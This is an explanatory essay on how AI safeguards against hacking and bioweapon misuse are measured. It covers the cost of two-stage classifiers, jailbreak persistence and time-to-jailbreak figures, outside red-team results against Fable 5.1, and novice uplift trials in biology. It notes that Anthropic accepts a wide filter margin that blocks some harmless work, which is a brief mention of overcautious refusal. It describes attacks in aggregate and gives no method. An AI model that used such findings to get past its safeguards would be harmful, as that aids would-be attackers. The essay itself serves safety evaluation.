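Suppose the first check costs 0.5% as much as the answer itself, the second costs 25% as much, and the first sends 2% of traffic to the second. Together they add 0.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1%, to the cost of answering. Running the second check on all traffic would cost 25 times as much. This matters for policy because a provider has a strong reason to limit its use of a filter that adds a quarter to every bill.

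Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* drew on two papers about these filters to explain the ones in Fable 5. Fable 5.1 uses the same two steps to filter hacking requests, and in Anthropic's tests its classifiers flagged every harmful example. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model is so good at hacking, and it expects that margin to keep blocking some harmless work. This choice corresponds to a row near the top of the first table.

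### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

Providers learn little from a fixed set of attacks about how a model holds up against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI therefore also measures whether its model withstands a series of attempts. A model that withstands 99% of independent attempts will withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But for biological misuse, the time its experts needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Protection also varied widely between companies and between kinds of request.

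Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle for somebody acting on impulse, and for most people without the institute's expertise. A state agency could finish it in a morning by assigning a few more people. The figure is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting how long a particular criminal would need, because the experts had experience from earlier systems and did not have to worry that the provider would close their accounts.

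Outside testers have since had more trouble getting past Fable 5.1's protection against hacking. Anthropic hired two firms, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. A third firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on tasks it had designed.

| Tester | Extent of the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 requests | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
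| Gray Swan | 24 pieces of code with known flaws | Flaws identified, which the rules permit, but no working attacks |
| Gray Swan | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two of the dual-use questions |

Trajectory Labs produced working attacks in four sessions, but each time a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could have achieved about as much without Fable's help. Anyone with access to both models could check this by giving the weaker one the same tasks on its own.

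These results are encouraging but less conclusive than they appear. Even with no successes in 100 harmful questions, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%, and 74 hours is less than two weeks' work for one person. Anthropic itself describes defeating the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

### Whether a refusal prevents harm

Even a perfect filter prevents harm only if the answers it blocks would have helped someone cause it. This is fairly easy to test in hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack works. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so real attacks would be harder. Still, the gap shows how much help a provider may withhold by giving a would-be attacker a weaker model.

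An equivalent test for a biological weapon would be unethical, so researchers use safer laboratory tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together resembled the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

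That is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. But with so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. AI could therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it.

The trial's detailed results slightly favor a benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that range includes 1, AI may have had no benefit.

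Novices gained much more from AI in a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who worked without AI. About 90% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

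The most likely explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work also requires manual skill, and a chatbot can't show someone that they are holding the pipette wrong. The need for this skill would protect less against beginners if a model could reliably guide them using a camera, or if they could pay a laboratory to do the difficult steps.

Hong and colleagues' participants also used models that are now more than a year old. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. According to Constantin, the company had already found in tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". The company was judging its own products, and the public can't examine most of the evidence. But a null result from 2025 is a weak reason to reject its conclusions, just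 as a test of Opus 5 would have been a poor guide to how well Mythos 5.1 attacks Firefox.

A trial with novices provides even less evidence about how much AI would help experts. Experts can already do the laboratory work and are more likely to notice when a model is wrong, so AI might save them weeks on the parts that slow them down, or it might add nothing if they already know the answers.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which Anthropic had teams, some of them experts, use Mythos 5.2 on two scientific projects, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. If 16 hours counts as two working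 days, 15 days is more than seven times as long.

The exercise had no group working without AI, so the saving is an estimate by people who had seen the model's output. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal in advance when a later model will cross it.

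These trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't, or assessed what AI had added, so none of them measured how well refusals work. To find out what a filter prevents, researchers would need to give one group a filtered model and another the same model without the filter, then compare how many in each group succeed at a safe substitute for the dangerous task. If 5% succeeded with the filter and 10% without it, a trial would need about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with fewer than 80 per group in Hong and colleagues' trial.
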